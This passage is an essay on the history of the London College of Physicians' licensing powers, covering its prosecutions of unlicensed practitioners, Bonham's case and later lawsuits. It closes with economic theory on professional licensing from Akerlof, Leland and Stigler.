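A doctor with a degree could still be dangerous. In November 1607 a Mr and Mrs Dowsing told the College's censors that William Aire, who had studied at Leiden University in the Netherlands, had given their daughter a medicine that made her vomit liquid and then blood until she died. A month later Aire was charged with giving dangerous medicine to a pregnant woman and practising after the College had told him to stop. He answered that he had a licence from Leiden, and the censors banned him from practising.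 He is probably the same man as William Eyre, a Leiden doctor whom the College ordered to stop in 1606 and convicted of illicit practice in 1613. If the Dowsings' account was true, the College was right to pursue him, though its bans do not seem to have worked.

The College fined Christopher Atkinson 40 shillings for illegal practice in February 1585, although he had an Oxford doctorate. In December he passed its examination. The later entries about him concern his refusal to pay his fees, for which the College threatened him with arrest in 1589.

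Other doctors also went from defendant to member, as these cases from the index show.

| Doctor | Degree | College's first action | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Symings | Oxford | Fined, 1553 | One of the elects, 1557 |
| John Nowell | Leiden | Fined 40 shillings, 1583 | Fellow, 1590 |
| Raphael Thorius | Leiden | Fined £3 6s. 8d., 1594 | Licensed, 1596 |
| John Argent | Cambridge | Accused, 1595 | Fellow, 1597 |
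| Baldwin Hamey | Leiden | Fined £5 and banned, 1602 | Licentiate, 1609 |
| Thomas Lodge | Avignon | Refused as ignorant, 1600; fined £5, 1603 | Licensed, 1610 |
| Thomas Pattison | Cambridge | Accused, 1607 | Fellow, 1610 |

Pelling and White found that a significant proportion of the people in their database were charged with being unlicensed and later became members. All who did so were men. Women could not take a degree, so they had no comparable route to membership, and in 1587 the College ordered a Mrs Court to prison on the ground that women were not allowed to practise.

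The College could reasonably say that these careers were not odd. A driver who is fined for having no licence may drive well and pass the test the next month. If a licensing body ignored every unlicensed practitioner who seemed competent, few people would apply. Argent fits this account well. In October 1595 he denied practising and said he wanted the College's goodwill. The College did not punish him, and he was a licentiate within a year and a half.

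Thorius's case is harder to classify. In 1594 he admitted that he had practised for three years among French people and other foreigners, and that a woman had choked to death after he made her vomit. The College fined him. On 3 December 1596 it banned him from practice after he said he had no other way to earn a living. On 23 December it granted him a licence for £4 a year. His skill cannot have changed much in twenty days, so the ban was probably about permission and payment. If he had been dangerous, the College should not have licensed him.

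John Halsey, an Oxford doctor, told the College in 1588 that the Ecclesiastical Commissioners were keeping him in London against his will. The College told him he could leave at once and pay nothing, pay £20 to practise in London, or go to prison.

These cases show that the people the College prosecuted were not necessarily incompetent, even in its own opinion. They do not prove that the College always punished competent men. Lodge failed two examinations before he passed, and he may have learned more medicine in the meantime. The College also did not reject Leiden degrees on principle, since William Paddy, who held one, became a licentiate in 1590 and a fellow in 1591.

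Thomas Bonham, whose Cambridge degree did not save him from prison, took his case to the courts, with far-reaching results.

### Surgeons, apothecaries and new remedies

Surgeons and apothecaries qualified by apprenticeship rather than by a degree. When the surgeons Roger Jenkins and Simon Read told Popham in 1602 that surgery required internal medicines, he answered that surgery and medicine were separate professions. His answer settled who could legally prescribe, but a surgeon's patient with syphilis or an infected wound might still need a drug.

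Good results did not necessarily protect a surgeon. Edward Messenger admitted in 1597 that he had given purgatives to an alderman in connection with an operation. According to the index, he gave the College the impression that he had done well, but it fined him £5 and forbade him to practise medicine. In 1612 the censors jailed the surgeon Peter Chamberlen for giving a woman a medicinal drink, and the Archbishop of Canterbury wrote on his behalf at the Queen's command. Chamberlen's family is now remembered for inventing the obstetric forceps, but the charge did not concern midwifery, so the case is not evidence that the College tried to suppress the forceps.

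*The place of the apothecary in the evolution of medical practice* describes how apothecaries asked the Queen in 1588 for a monopoly on making and selling medicines, and accused physicians of making medicines themselves. The request failed. Each trade wanted to keep the other out of its work, and either exclusion would have left patients with fewer people to buy from.

The College was still pursuing trained surgeons in the nineteenth century. In 1808 Hector Campbell, a former naval surgeon, was convicted of practising without its licence, after an indictment rather than a hearing before the censors. He was fined and imprisoned. Ex-Classics' *The Newgate Calendar*, a reprint of a popular collection of criminal cases, describes him as "a man of science and skill" who could easily have passed the examination if pride had not stopped him.

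The College's record on new remedies is mixed. Followers of Paracelsus preferred chemical medicines, made from metals and minerals, to the mostly herbal mixtures of Galen's tradition. In November 1605 the College's censors tested Robert Fludd, an Oxford doctor, on both kinds of medicine, and he did badly. They let him practise the following February because they thought him educated, although his answers had still not fully satisfied them. In May they heard that he was boasting about his own medicines and looking down on Galen's. Fludd denied it, and they told him to be more modest and to respect the fellows if he wanted a licence. His attitude to Galen seems to have worried them more than his medicines did.

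Some of the drugs deserved suspicion. Peter Piers went to prison in 1587 for pills of antimony, mercury and turbith that had killed some of his patients. In 1596 a clothworker's wife reported that Nicholas Kellaway's treatment had left her husband with a swollen tongue and no teeth. The censors tested Kellaway's ointment with gold and confirmed that it contained mercury. In 1611 they told Jacob Domingo, by then a licentiate, that he must know what was in the medicines he gave. He had given an antidote of unknown contents to a Lady Drury and a dog, and both had died.

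The index to 1608 contains no clear case of the College suppressing a treatment that later proved useful. The College punished people for using gold, mercury and antimony, which did not become the basis of later medicine, though doctors went on giving mercury for syphilis for centuries. Any loss from the College's reliance on Galen more likely came from work that nobody did, because a young doctor who expected to be examined on Galen had good reason to spend his time studying him.

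After 1660 the College faced a rival source of new ideas in the Royal Society, which promoted experimental science. According to Friday (2025), in *The Royal Society of London and the Royal College of Physicians*, a common theme in the histories of the two bodies is the College's concern that the Society was critical of its Galenic tradition and was competing with it directly. The College believed in the old medicine and also had a professional interest in it.

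### Fellowship and the English universities

Even a doctor who passed every examination might never get a vote, but influence helped. On 22 December 1605 the College made three men fellows, all of whom had letters from great officers of state or lords at court. Two of them, Matthew Gwinne and Edward Elwin, had English doctorates and had already passed examinations. The third, Thomas Rawlins, had been in trouble several times for unlicensed practice and had Popham's support.

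Over time the College turned its preferences into rules. In 1688 it published an account of its ranks, which the hostile editor of the statutes reprinted. The rank of candidate was open only to physicians who had a doctorate from Oxford or Cambridge and four years' practice, and who were not foreigners. Fellows came from this rank, and James II had recently raised the limit on fellows from forty to eighty. Foreigners and graduates of other universities could become licentiates, whose number was unlimited. The College therefore said it was "very far from being a Monopoly", since it could not reject anyone duly qualified.

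The same editor told a story that contradicts this claim. In 1683 a Cambridge bachelor of medicine who also worked in pharmacy passed the three examinations. The officers asked him to delay his admission as a licentiate until he had given up pharmacy and taken his doctorate, after which he could enter as a candidate without further examination. He did both. But in 1687 the College kept putting him off while it wrote new statutes, then told him he must formally renounce the Company of Apothecaries. The story gives only his side, and he was plainly bitter. If his account is accurate, the College had already found him competent and shut him out because of his ties to a rival trade.

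The editor also claimed that the College let others in as honorary fellows, without examination, for £80 or £100, but he offered no independent proof.

The restriction on fellowship mattered more as Scottish medical schools grew. In *Intelligence*, a physician who had refused to apply for a licence claimed that the College had been open to graduates of every university for more than 200 years, until Oxford and Cambridge men narrowed the by-laws in the mid-eighteenth century to check the rise of Edinburgh. The College's own account shows that it already required English degrees in 1688, so he was wrong about when the restriction began, but the College's members may have found the rule more useful once Edinburgh was producing serious competitors.

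Graduates of Oxford and Cambridge had to belong to the Church of England, so the rule also kept all Protestant Dissenters out of the fellowship, as petitioners complained in *Miscellanies*.

### The siege and the lawsuits

In 1767 licentiates formed the Society of Collegiate Physicians to campaign to change the rules. They refused to admit fellows, according to AIM25's *Society of Collegiate Physicians*, a description of the group's minute book. That September they attacked the College.

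According to Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry for the satirical print *Protesting licentiates marching to the Royal College of Physicians in 1767*, the licentiates marched with staves from a tavern in St Paul's Churchyard to the College's building in Warwick Lane. They forced the gate, smashed windows and had a blacksmith help them through the locked door of the hall, where Sir William Browne, then president, was meeting his colleagues. Their arrival ended the meeting. Among the crowd were William Hunter, George Fordyce and Maxwell Garthshore. Hunter was one of the leading anatomists of the age, so ignorance could not plausibly explain his lack of a vote.

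The date is uncertain. Wellcome Collection gives 24 or 30 September 1767, and the Royal College of Physicians' *Timeline* gives 1767, but an online exhibition by the College describes two break-ins in 1768 that disrupted the election of officers.

Three disputes over admission became well known, and the College won all of them:

- **Schomberg.** Isaac Schomberg, who had a Cambridge doctorate, claimed a right to admission. When the College refused, he appealed to the Lord Chancellor and senior judges as its visitors, or outside supervisors. In 1753 they decided that they had no jurisdiction. The College made him a fellow many years later.
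- **Askew.** After the siege, licentiates challenged the right of Anthony Askew and other fellows to hold office, because the College had kept licentiates out of the election. In 1768 the Court of King's Bench ruled against them. A licence to practise did not make a man a fellow.
- **Stanger.** Christopher Stanger, an Edinburgh graduate and licentiate, asked King's Bench to make the College examine him for a fellowship. The case was before the court when Champney, in *To the legislature, the profession in general, and the public at large*, wrote about it in 1797. Stanger lost that year.

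In 1834 a reviewer of Sir George Tuthill's pamphlet *Vindiciæ Medicæ; or, a Defence of the College of Physicians* wrote that King's Bench had always decided for the fellows, so the licentiates were wrong to call their exclusion illegal. The judges had settled only that the by-laws were lawful, and the reviewer thought it far more difficult to say what the law ought to be. Another, harsher reviewer called the College an "obsolete, but tyrannical monopoly".

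### How far bad degrees excuse the College

The College had good reasons to examine doctors for itself. In February 1553 it rejected Simon Ludford, an apothecary and former Franciscan, and David Lawton, a coppersmith. Both men obtained medical degrees from Oxford. The College complained to the university in 1556 that Ludford had answered worse than a child and that Lawton could not decline the Latin noun *corpus*. Oxford at first reminded the College how many skilful doctors it had supplied. It then admitted that it had given degrees to unlearned men, and set up a course of study to prevent this happening again. When Ludford tried Cambridge, Oxford warned Cambridge, which expelled him.

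Presenting foreign credentials could land a practitioner in jail. In 1588 Paul Fairfax, who had been advertising a potion called *Aqua Coelestis*, produced letters to show that he had a doctorate from Frankfurt. The College decided that the letters were forged and jailed him, even though he also had a letter from the Lord Chamberlain.

At the start of the nineteenth century, a person could still buy a Scottish medical doctorate for a modest fee without entering Scotland, according to *Warfare and the launch of medical reform in Britain, 1793–1811* (Mackintosh, 2021). Adam Smith had already written about this trade in degrees. Unlike a patient, a competent examiner could tell a bought degree from one earned in the lecture rooms of Edinburgh.

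The College's own admissions were open to suspicion. In 1569 it summoned one of its fellows, George Walker, over claims that he had falsely examined and approved physicians from Norwich. A witness said that Walker had taken more than 200 marks from unlicensed doctors. The College fined him 40 shillings, partly for refusing to appear. It had made Ludford a fellow in 1563. He may have learned a great deal in the previous ten years, or the College may have lowered its standards for him.

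The existence of bad degrees justifies examining every doctor, including graduates of Oxford and Cambridge. It also justifies turning away Fairfax, and stopping Aire from practising until he could answer for the deaths and injuries his patients' families reported. It is a weaker reason for relying so heavily on Galen, since a fair test of competence could have allowed for newer learning. It does not explain why Halsey could practise if he paid £20.

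Doubts about competence cannot justify denying a vote to licentiates who had passed the College's examination. In a defence circulated in 1834 and printed in *College of Physicians*, the College said that it would license a doctor from any university in the world after two years' residence there, if he proved his competence in an examination. It said that a fellow had "no advantage whatever over the Licentiate, with reference to the public". The College preferred Oxford and Cambridge graduates as fellows in order to encourage future physicians to get what it considered the best education, and it pointed out that it sometimes elected eminent licentiates too. It was defending the honour of the profession, and it conceded that the men it excluded were fit to treat patients.

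The licentiates also answered the argument about honour. In *The College of Physicians*, an 1833 petition to the House of Commons, London physicians pointed out that several of the College's six founders had held foreign degrees, and that the charter did not distinguish between universities. *Part III. Analecta*, published in 1827, had already proposed that the College could set its requirements as high as it liked, so long as everyone who met them became a full member. This would keep standards high without creating a class of physicians without a vote. According to Wellcome Collection, the College agreed in 1834 to open its fellowship to graduates of other universities.

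## What the courts decided about the College's powers

Thomas Bonham, a qualified doctor from outside the College of Physicians, sued it and won. He studied at St John's College, Cambridge, and became a doctor of medicine in 1595. According to MDDUS, an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, he first attached himself to the Barber-Surgeons' company in London. When the company failed to get the recognition it wanted from Parliament in 1605, he applied to the College of Physicians. The censors turned him down and told him to study more.

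He tried again the following spring. The Centre for Metropolitan History's *BONHAM, Thomas* (2004), part of the database of irregular practitioners, records that the censors examined him on 14 April 1606, found his answers beside the point, fined him £5 and told him to stop practising. He carried on. In October he ignored a summons, so they fined him another £10 and decided to arrest him. On 7 November he came to the College with a lawyer, put on his hat and announced that he would practise on his university's authority, whatever the College thought. The censors sent him to prison.

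Six days later the Court of Common Pleas, which mainly heard lawsuits between private people, freed him. The College had not expected this, since Chief Justice Popham had refused to release one of its prisoners in 1602.

### The judges' opinion of May 1607

James I then asked Popham and the Lord Chancellor, Lord Ellesmere, to look into the College's powers. They called in five more judges, and on 1 May 1607 the seven men answered a list of questions. *Medical Jurisprudence, Volume 3 (of 3)*, by Paris and Fonblanque, reprints the answers. The questions do not name Bonham, but several fit his case closely.

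The judges sided with the College on almost everything. Graduates of Oxford and Cambridge needed its licence to practise in London and had to let it examine them. The College's censors could jail people for malpractice without bail, and their verdict was final, so a person they jailed could not sue for false imprisonment to argue that his treatment had been good.

The judges thought it "doubtful" that the College could jail a competent doctor merely for practising without a licence, since the law already set a penalty of £5 a month. But they suggested that if the College made its own ordinance against unlicensed practice, it could fine and imprison anyone who broke it. On this view, the College could give itself by ordinance a power that the judges doubted Parliament had granted.

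The opinion was advice to the king and did not decide a lawsuit, so judges in later cases were free to disagree with it. Still, the College learned from it what seven senior lawyers thought. Two of them, Walmesley and Warburton, later sat on Bonham's case and took opposite sides.

### Two lawsuits with different results

In June 1607 the president asked the fellows to remember when Bonham had practised. That month the College sued him in the Court of King's Bench for a year of unlicensed practice, at £5 a month. In the court record, which Goodall printed, Bonham admitted practising but argued that the 1523 Act exempted Cambridge graduates. Early in 1609 the court rejected this defence and ordered him to pay the £60, half to the king and half to the College, plus another £12 for damages and costs.

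Bonham had meanwhile brought his own suit in the Court of Common Pleas, claiming £100 for false imprisonment over his week in jail in 1606. The defendants were College president Henry Atkins, three other physicians and two of the College's servants.

Bonham was in prison again for part of 1609. According to MDDUS, he could not pay the £60 and stayed there until he won his own case. The College's minutes suggest that he may have got out earlier. In October 1609 the Archbishop of Canterbury wrote that Bonham had been in prison for some months, and threatened to take the matter to "the Lords" unless the College released him. After hearing a deputation from the College, the archbishop agreed that Bonham should submit and drop his lawsuits. The database's editors presume that the College then released him. Bonham did not drop his suit against the College. By 1 March 1610 the College had lost it,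 and the fellows hoped that God would act "lest medicine perishes and quacks triumph".

Neither of the two law reports that Goodall printed gives the sum Bonham won. The £40 sometimes linked with the 1610 result may have been his damages. That would be compatible with both reports, because the judges were deciding whether the College was liable and would usually have left the amount for later. An award of £40 would have been less than the £72 he owed from the other case.

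The two judgments are compatible. King's Bench decided that Bonham owed money for practising without a licence, and Common Pleas decided that the College could not jail him for it. Sir Edward Coke, Chief Justice of Common Pleas, accepted that the College could sue for £5 a month. He wrote that he had shown his judgment to Sir Thomas Fleming, Chief Justice of King's Bench, who approved it.

### How Coke reached his decision

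Of the five judges who heard Bonham's suit, Coke, Daniel and Warburton sided with Bonham, while Foster and Walmesley supported the College. The judges decided the case on the facts in the lawyers' written pleadings. The College's lawyers alleged that Bonham was insufficiently qualified, had practised without a licence and had defied the censors, but not that he had harmed a patient.

In *Dr. Bonham's Case*, Coke began with the charter's two penal clauses. One set a fixed penalty for unlicensed practice. The other left the punishment for malpractice open, because the harm could range from slight to very serious. Only the malpractice clause mentioned prison, so Coke concluded that the censors could imprison people for malpractice but not for practising without a licence.

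Coke then argued that this reading fit the rest of the law. A practitioner who injured someone's body might fairly be punished in his own, by imprisonment, but a good doctor without a licence had injured nobody. The charter also set no penalty for less than a month's unlicensed practice. Coke thought this was deliberate, since noblemen and gentlemen who fell ill while visiting London often sent for their own physicians from the country. If the censors could jail a man for a single day's practice, that allowance would be worthless, and they could punish him repeatedly for the same month in addition to the £5 fine.

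Coke's best-known argument was that the censors should not try people for unlicensed practice, because an old legal maxim held that no one may be a judge in his own cause. The censors would summon the defendant, judge him and take half the penalty for the College. A suit in the royal courts avoided this problem because the College appeared as an ordinary claimant before judges who had no share in the penalty.

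The College's lawyers replied by citing the words "any Article or Clause" in the Act of 1553. Coke answered that the Act gave the College's officers power only according to the "tenor and meaning" of the earlier law. In his view, Parliament had required jailers to take the College's lawful prisoners but had not added any new grounds for imprisonment.

Coke found that even if the censors had the power to punish Bonham, they had misused it. The president had joined in fining him, though the charter gave that job to the censors alone. They had claimed his fines for the College when the money belonged to the king. They had not jailed him at once, as they should have, and had kept no proper written record. Coke thought judges should read the censors' powers strictly because the censors could hold a prisoner until they chose to free him.

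Goodall also printed a second report of the case, by Brownlow and Goldesborough, which gives Walmesley's dissent at more length. Walmesley thought a law that set no punishment for people who broke it would be a "vain Law". He argued that patients already trusted the College's physicians with their lives, so Parliament could reasonably trust them with the power to punish, whereas a university might give a man a degree as a favour. He also thought the College was a kind of court, which could jail Bonham for his contemptuous answers. Coke replied that Parliament had given the College authority but had not made it a court, and that Bonham had merely stated his case as his lawyer advised.

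Walmesley was right that enforcement would be harder without prison. King's Bench took about a year and a half to decide the College's claim against Bonham, and Bonham could treat patients in the meantime. But the charter already set a heavy penalty of £60 a year, so Walmesley was in effect arguing for a quicker and harsher one.

The judges did not settle whether Cambridge doctors needed a licence. Daniel thought they did not, Warburton thought they did, and Coke did not address the question, though he praised Cambridge, his own university, at length. In a later ruling that Paris and Fonblanque reprint, the judges held that a university degree gave a doctor a good reputation but no right to practise in London. They considered the College a better judge of physicians than the universities were.

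### "Common right and reason"

While explaining why the censors could not judge their own cause, Coke made a much broader claim that lawyers have argued about ever since. He wrote that when an Act of Parliament is "against common right and reason", contradictory or impossible to carry out, the common law (the law English judges developed through their decisions) will "control" it and treat it as void.

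On one reading, Coke was claiming that judges could strike down Acts of Parliament. On a more modest reading, he meant only that judges should not apply an Act in a way that produces an absurd or unjust result. According to MDDUS, John Adams, the future American president, was in a colonial courtroom in 1761 when a lawyer cited Coke's remark, and later called that the moment when "the child Independence was born".

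Some of Coke's examples fit the modest reading. Under one Act about monasteries, an abbot could not use the common seal while the prior held it, and any deed he sealed after taking it back was void. Nobody could obey such a rule. In another example, Parliament gives a man the right to hear every case that arises in his manor. Coke thought the man still could not hear a case in which he was a party, though the rest of the Act would remain in force.

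The other report supports the stronger reading. In Brownlow and Goldesborough's version, Coke said that statutes made "against Law and Right" are null, including any that make a man judge in his own cause. The disagreement therefore predates the later readers who wanted to make Coke more radical. His contemporaries may have heard him make a bolder claim than the one he published.

Bonham would have won without either reading, because Coke had already concluded that Parliament never gave the censors power to jail people for unlicensed practice. The 1523 Act stayed in force, and Coke ended his judgment by advising the College on how to use it properly.

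### Groenvelt and the censors' immunity

Coke had also said that someone jailed by the censors could sue them and challenge the reason for his imprisonment. In the 1690s, the censors fined Joannes Groenvelt, a Dutch physician, £20 for malpractice and jailed him after a woman and her husband complained that his medicine had left her ill. Groenvelt tested Coke's view by suing the censors for assault and false imprisonment in *Groenvelt v Burwell*.

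In 1700 Chief Justice Holt and his colleagues in King's Bench decided for the censors. Holt reasoned that Parliament had made the censors judges of what counted as bad treatment. Since they could fine and imprison people, they were judges in the full legal sense, and nobody could sue a judge for a judicial decision. Holt compared them to jurors, who could not be punished for a verdict that went against the evidence. He dismissed Coke's contrary view in Bonham's case as a side remark unnecessary to the decision, and said Coke had been "carried away by his affection to his Alma Mater".

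Holt left the censors subject to some legal checks. A prisoner could ask King's Bench to call up the record of his conviction and review whether the censors had kept within their authority. Officials who exceeded their powers could still be sued, such as tax officers who charged duty on a drink that the law did not tax, an example Holt gave. On this reasoning Bonham would still have won, because the censors had no power to jail him for unlicensed practice. Groenvelt lost because they did have power over malpractice, and the court would not decide for itself whether his medicine was bad.

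The two cases gave the censors a reason to accuse people of malpractice. A man they jailed for lacking a licence could sue them, but they owed no damages for a finding of malpractice, even a wrong one. Holt also held that they did not have to say which drugs the patient had taken, and that their decision stood even if the witnesses had not been under oath.

The maxim against judging one's own cause also had limits. Coke had applied it to the College's share of a penalty, but Holt did not extend it to the professional rivalry between the censors and the physicians they tried.

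### Rose and the apothecaries

William Rose, a London apothecary, treated a butcher named John Seale. Rose made up and sold him several medicines without a physician's prescription, and charged nothing for the advice. The College sued Rose for £5, the penalty for one month of unlicensed practice. The sum was small, but almost every apothecary in London worked in much the same way, so the outcome would affect them too.

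Dickens Journals Online reproduces a signed statement in which Seale complained that Rose had left him worse than before and charged him nearly £50. Seale then went to the College's dispensary, which cured him in about six weeks with less than 40 shillings' worth of medicine. Although the College could have made this a case about bad treatment, it sued over the missing licence, so the courts never decided whether Rose had harmed Seale.

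After three rounds of argument, the judges of Queen's Bench (as King's Bench was called under a queen) all agreed that Rose had practised medicine unlawfully. The Society of Apothecaries took the case to the House of Lords, then the highest court of appeal.

Rose's lawyers argued that the judgment would ruin every apothecary in London. They said that selling a few lozenges for a cold was not practising as a physician, particularly when the apothecary took no fee for advice. They warned that the rich would have to pay a physician even for a servant's minor illness, and that the poor would get no help at all. People who fell ill at night usually sent for an apothecary, who they said would now be afraid to treat them.

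The College's lawyers replied that its members advised the poor for free, that its dispensaries sold medicines for a third or less of what apothecaries charged, and that anyone could help a neighbour in an emergency. They also argued that dangerous diseases often begin with mild symptoms, which apothecaries had not been trained to recognise. A man who sold drugs, they added, would always prescribe plenty of them, and Seale's bill was a good example. But the dispensaries only partly helped the poor, who would still have needed an available physician whenever they fell ill.

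On 15 March 1704 the House of Lords reversed the judgment. Its order gives no reasons, so it is unclear which of Rose's arguments succeeded. Because the jury had found that Rose took no fee for advice, a cautious lawyer might have limited the decision to apothecaries who charged only for their drugs. Even on that narrow reading, the College could no longer use its monopoly against the ordinary business of the apothecaries, its largest group of competitors.

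### What changed in practice

The College went on prosecuting people after it lost to Bonham. It jailed the surgeon Peter Chamberlen in 1612 and convicted the Leiden doctor William Eyre the following year. A year-by-year count of the hearings would show whether prosecutions became less common after 1610. The charter of 1617 then gave the College the power to imprison that Coke had denied it.

The College continued to win money in the ordinary courts. The table shows some of its claims under the £5 rule. Most come from Goodall's collection, and four later verdicts come from the part reproduced by Linguistic DNA.

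| Defendant | Claim or award | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edmund Gardiner | £60 | College won after about three years, by early 1609 |
| Thomas Bonham | £60, plus £12 damages and costs | College won, 1609 |
| Butler | £60 | College won, 1630; upheld on appeal, 1632 |
| John Bugge | £55 | College won, by 1639 |
| John Bourne | £40 | College won, 1674 |
| Adrian Huybert | £100 | College won, 1676 |
| Frederick Harder | £25 | College won, 1683 |
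| Nathaniel Merry | £40 | College won, 1683 |
| Richard Stone | £45 | College won, 1683 |
| William Rose | £5 | College won, then lost in the House of Lords, 1704 |

The table shows that judges were willing to enforce the licensing rule for most of a century after Coke's decision. It cannot show how often the College won, because Goodall had little reason to look for the College's defeats, although he did print its loss to Bonham.

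Butler's case also narrowed one of the few defences for people without a licence. Butler relied on the Act of 1543 that protected herb-users. In 1630 the judges of Common Pleas held that the Act protected people who helped their neighbours out of charity, but not those who practised for money. King's Bench upheld the result two years later because Butler had claimed to treat more illnesses than the Act listed. Its judges could not agree whether Parliament had repealed the 1543 Act in 1553.

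The College may also have become more careful about how it imprisoned people. Paris and Fonblanque reprint a warrant from 1640 that sent Christopher Barton, who claimed to cure people by touch, to the Wood Street jail. Four censors issued it in writing, without the president. It accused Barton of treating patients unskilfully and named two of them and the mother of a third. This follows much of Coke's advice. The warrant survives because the sheriffs had to explain to the king's judges why Barton was in prison, so the censors had good reason to expect a judge to read it. One warrant doesn't establish that they were always this careful, or that their better-written accusations were fairer.

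Going to court took money and time. Bonham brought a lawyer to his hearing in 1606, and one of the king's senior barristers, Serjeant Dodridge, later argued his case. It is unclear who paid them. An archbishop supported Bonham by the end, but he still went to prison twice and waited more than three years for a judgment. The Society of Apothecaries supported Rose, and it could justify spending far more than £5 because all its members had something to gain. Money did not guarantee success, though, and Butler lost even after his lawyers had argued his case over several court terms.

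Most irregular practitioners probably could not afford a lawsuit. Someone the censors had fined £2 or £5 would have found it much cheaper to pay, or to promise to stop, than to hire a lawyer. Bonham's victory may have helped such people indirectly if it made the censors more cautious. It may also have helped at least one person who knew him. In July 1614 the College accused a surgeon named George Perin of practising medicine. Perin produced a document in Bonham's handwriting and said Bonham was responsible, and the College let Perin go with a warning.

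## What economic theory predicts when members control entry

Walmesley, who dissented in Bonham's case, was willing to trust the College's physicians with the power to punish their competitors, but Coke was not, partly because the College took a share of the penalty. Economists have approached the same disagreement by asking what sellers stand to gain when they decide who else may sell. They use models to explain how a licence can help buyers, and why the sellers who issue it will probably make it too hard to get.

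### Buyers who cannot judge quality

The best-known argument for licensing comes from Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, which describes a used-car market in which sellers know whether their cars are good but buyers do not. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale then gets worse, so the price falls further.

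In Akerlof's numerical example the market disappears. Suppose that owners value their cars at anywhere from nothing to £2,000, spread evenly, and that buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Every car ought to change hands. But at a price of £1,000, only owners who value their cars at £1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth £500 on average to their owners and £750 to buyers, who refuse to pay £1,000. The same happens at any other price, so nobody buys a car.

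Akerlof listed the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers, along with guarantees and brand names, among the remedies for buyers' uncertainty about quality. Parliament had made a similar argument in the Act of 1512. But Akerlof warned that such institutions concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

Akerlof's argument fits Tudor medicine imperfectly because it assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Physicians who followed Galen sincerely believed in treatments that often did nothing. In Akerlof's model, good cars stay on the market if buyers and sellers are equally unsure about each one. A licence could still protect Londoners from deliberate frauds, but it could not help them find effective treatments if the examiners did not know which ones worked.

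### A standard that the members set

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland added a minimum standard to a market like Akerlof's. He found that the standard would make people better off overall in a number of cases, although it was not generally the ideal remedy. He concluded that a profession that set its own standard would probably set it too high.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a city has 100 practitioners whose skill runs evenly from 0 to 100, and each can treat one patient a day. Each could earn a penny a day in other work for every point of skill, so a practitioner with a skill of 40 could earn 40 pence. Patients cannot judge a practitioner's skill, so everyone charges the same price. The keenest patient will pay up to 50 pence plus 2 pence for each point of average skill, and each further patient will pay a penny less than the one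 before.

| Minimum skill for a licence | Patients treated | Average skill | Price (pence) | Patients' total gain | Practitioners' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 25 | 75 | 62.5 | 100 | 2,812.5 | 2,812.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 150 | 1,250 | 3,750 |

A patient's gain is the most he would have paid minus the price, and a practitioner's gain is the price minus what he could have earned elsewhere.

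Without licensing, the price is 50 pence and everyone with a skill above 50 does other work. Requiring a minimum skill of 25 removes the worst practitioners, which makes patients willing to pay more and brings the best practitioners into medicine. More patients get better treatment. A minimum of 25 is the best standard for patients and practitioners taken together.

The practitioners as a group do best with a minimum of 50, which cuts the number of patients treated from 75 to 50 and raises the price by half. The remaining patients get more skilled practitioners, but patients as a whole gain exactly as much as they did without licensing. The combined gain to patients and practitioners is twice what it was without licensing, so even a self-interested standard beats having none in this example, but all of the improvement goes to the practitioners. If they cared about income per member, they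 would set a higher minimum. A minimum of 60 would leave 40 members gaining an average of 90 pence a day each, compared with 75 pence at a minimum of 50.

These results depend on the assumptions. If patients valued a point of skill at 1 penny instead of 2, no minimum standard would raise the combined gain. The blog Healthcare Economist, summarising Leland's mathematics, lists three conditions that favour licensing: buyers care a lot about quality, they keep buying when the price rises, and quality is cheap to provide. The third condition probably does not hold for medicine. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger reversed the assumption that better practitioners give up better alternatives. Several of Leland's conclusions then failed, and Metzger argued that a lemons problem does not by itself justify licensing.

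The example also favors licensing bodies by assuming that their examination measures skill perfectly. An examination on Galen would have turned away some good practitioners and let in some poor ones, so patients would have paid for the restriction and got less in return.

### How small groups win control of entry

Leland's model does not explain why a government would let a profession set its own standard. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The article became closely identified with the idea of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used that phrase in it.

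Stigler thought an industry with political power would usually prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because new firms would enter to share the cash. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since the Board was created in 1938. He thought an industry would also try to weaken substitutes for its product, as butter producers did with margarine. The College's attempts to stop apothecaries from prescribing fit this second aim well.

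The public loses from such arrangements but has little reason to fight them. Suppose a monopoly moves £600 a year from 60,000 Londoners to 30 physicians. Each physician gains £20, which is worth considerable effort to protect. Each Londoner loses less than two and a half pence and would spend more than that to find out about the loss.

The physicians still have to cooperate, but each will share in the monopoly even if he contributes nothing to the campaign. According to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that compact groups of producers overcome this free-rider problem more easily. Thirty physicians who meet regularly can see who is not helping, but 60,000 patients cannot.

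Stigler tested his theory on the dates when American states first licensed eleven occupations. He expected earlier licensing where an occupation was larger and more concentrated in big cities. Physicians got licensing laws earlier in states where more of them worked in big cities, but their numbers made no clear difference. Across all eleven occupations, fewer than half of the results were statistically significant. Those all went in the direction he expected, but he admitted that the results were "not robust". He also found that licensed professions earned more than unlicensed ones in 1960. He assumed that the licensed professions had earned more before licensing too, so the gap does not measure what licences were worth.

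Stigler's account of elections and party funds does not apply to 1518, when the founders needed the support of only the king and Wolsey. The College's later history better fits his prediction that a profession will struggle when the people it harms can easily act together. The apothecaries, who backed Rose's appeal, could act together easily, but London's patients never had a comparable organisation.

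Capture is a tendency with exceptions. The economist Sam Peltzman accepts that the theory fits trucking and occupational licensing but thinks it has trouble explaining the environmental and other social regulation that was spreading when Stigler wrote (*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, Conversable Economist, 2022). ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) likewise rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. The theory should fit the College well, because its members were the regulator from the start and did not have to win one over.

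### Smith and Friedman on medical licensing

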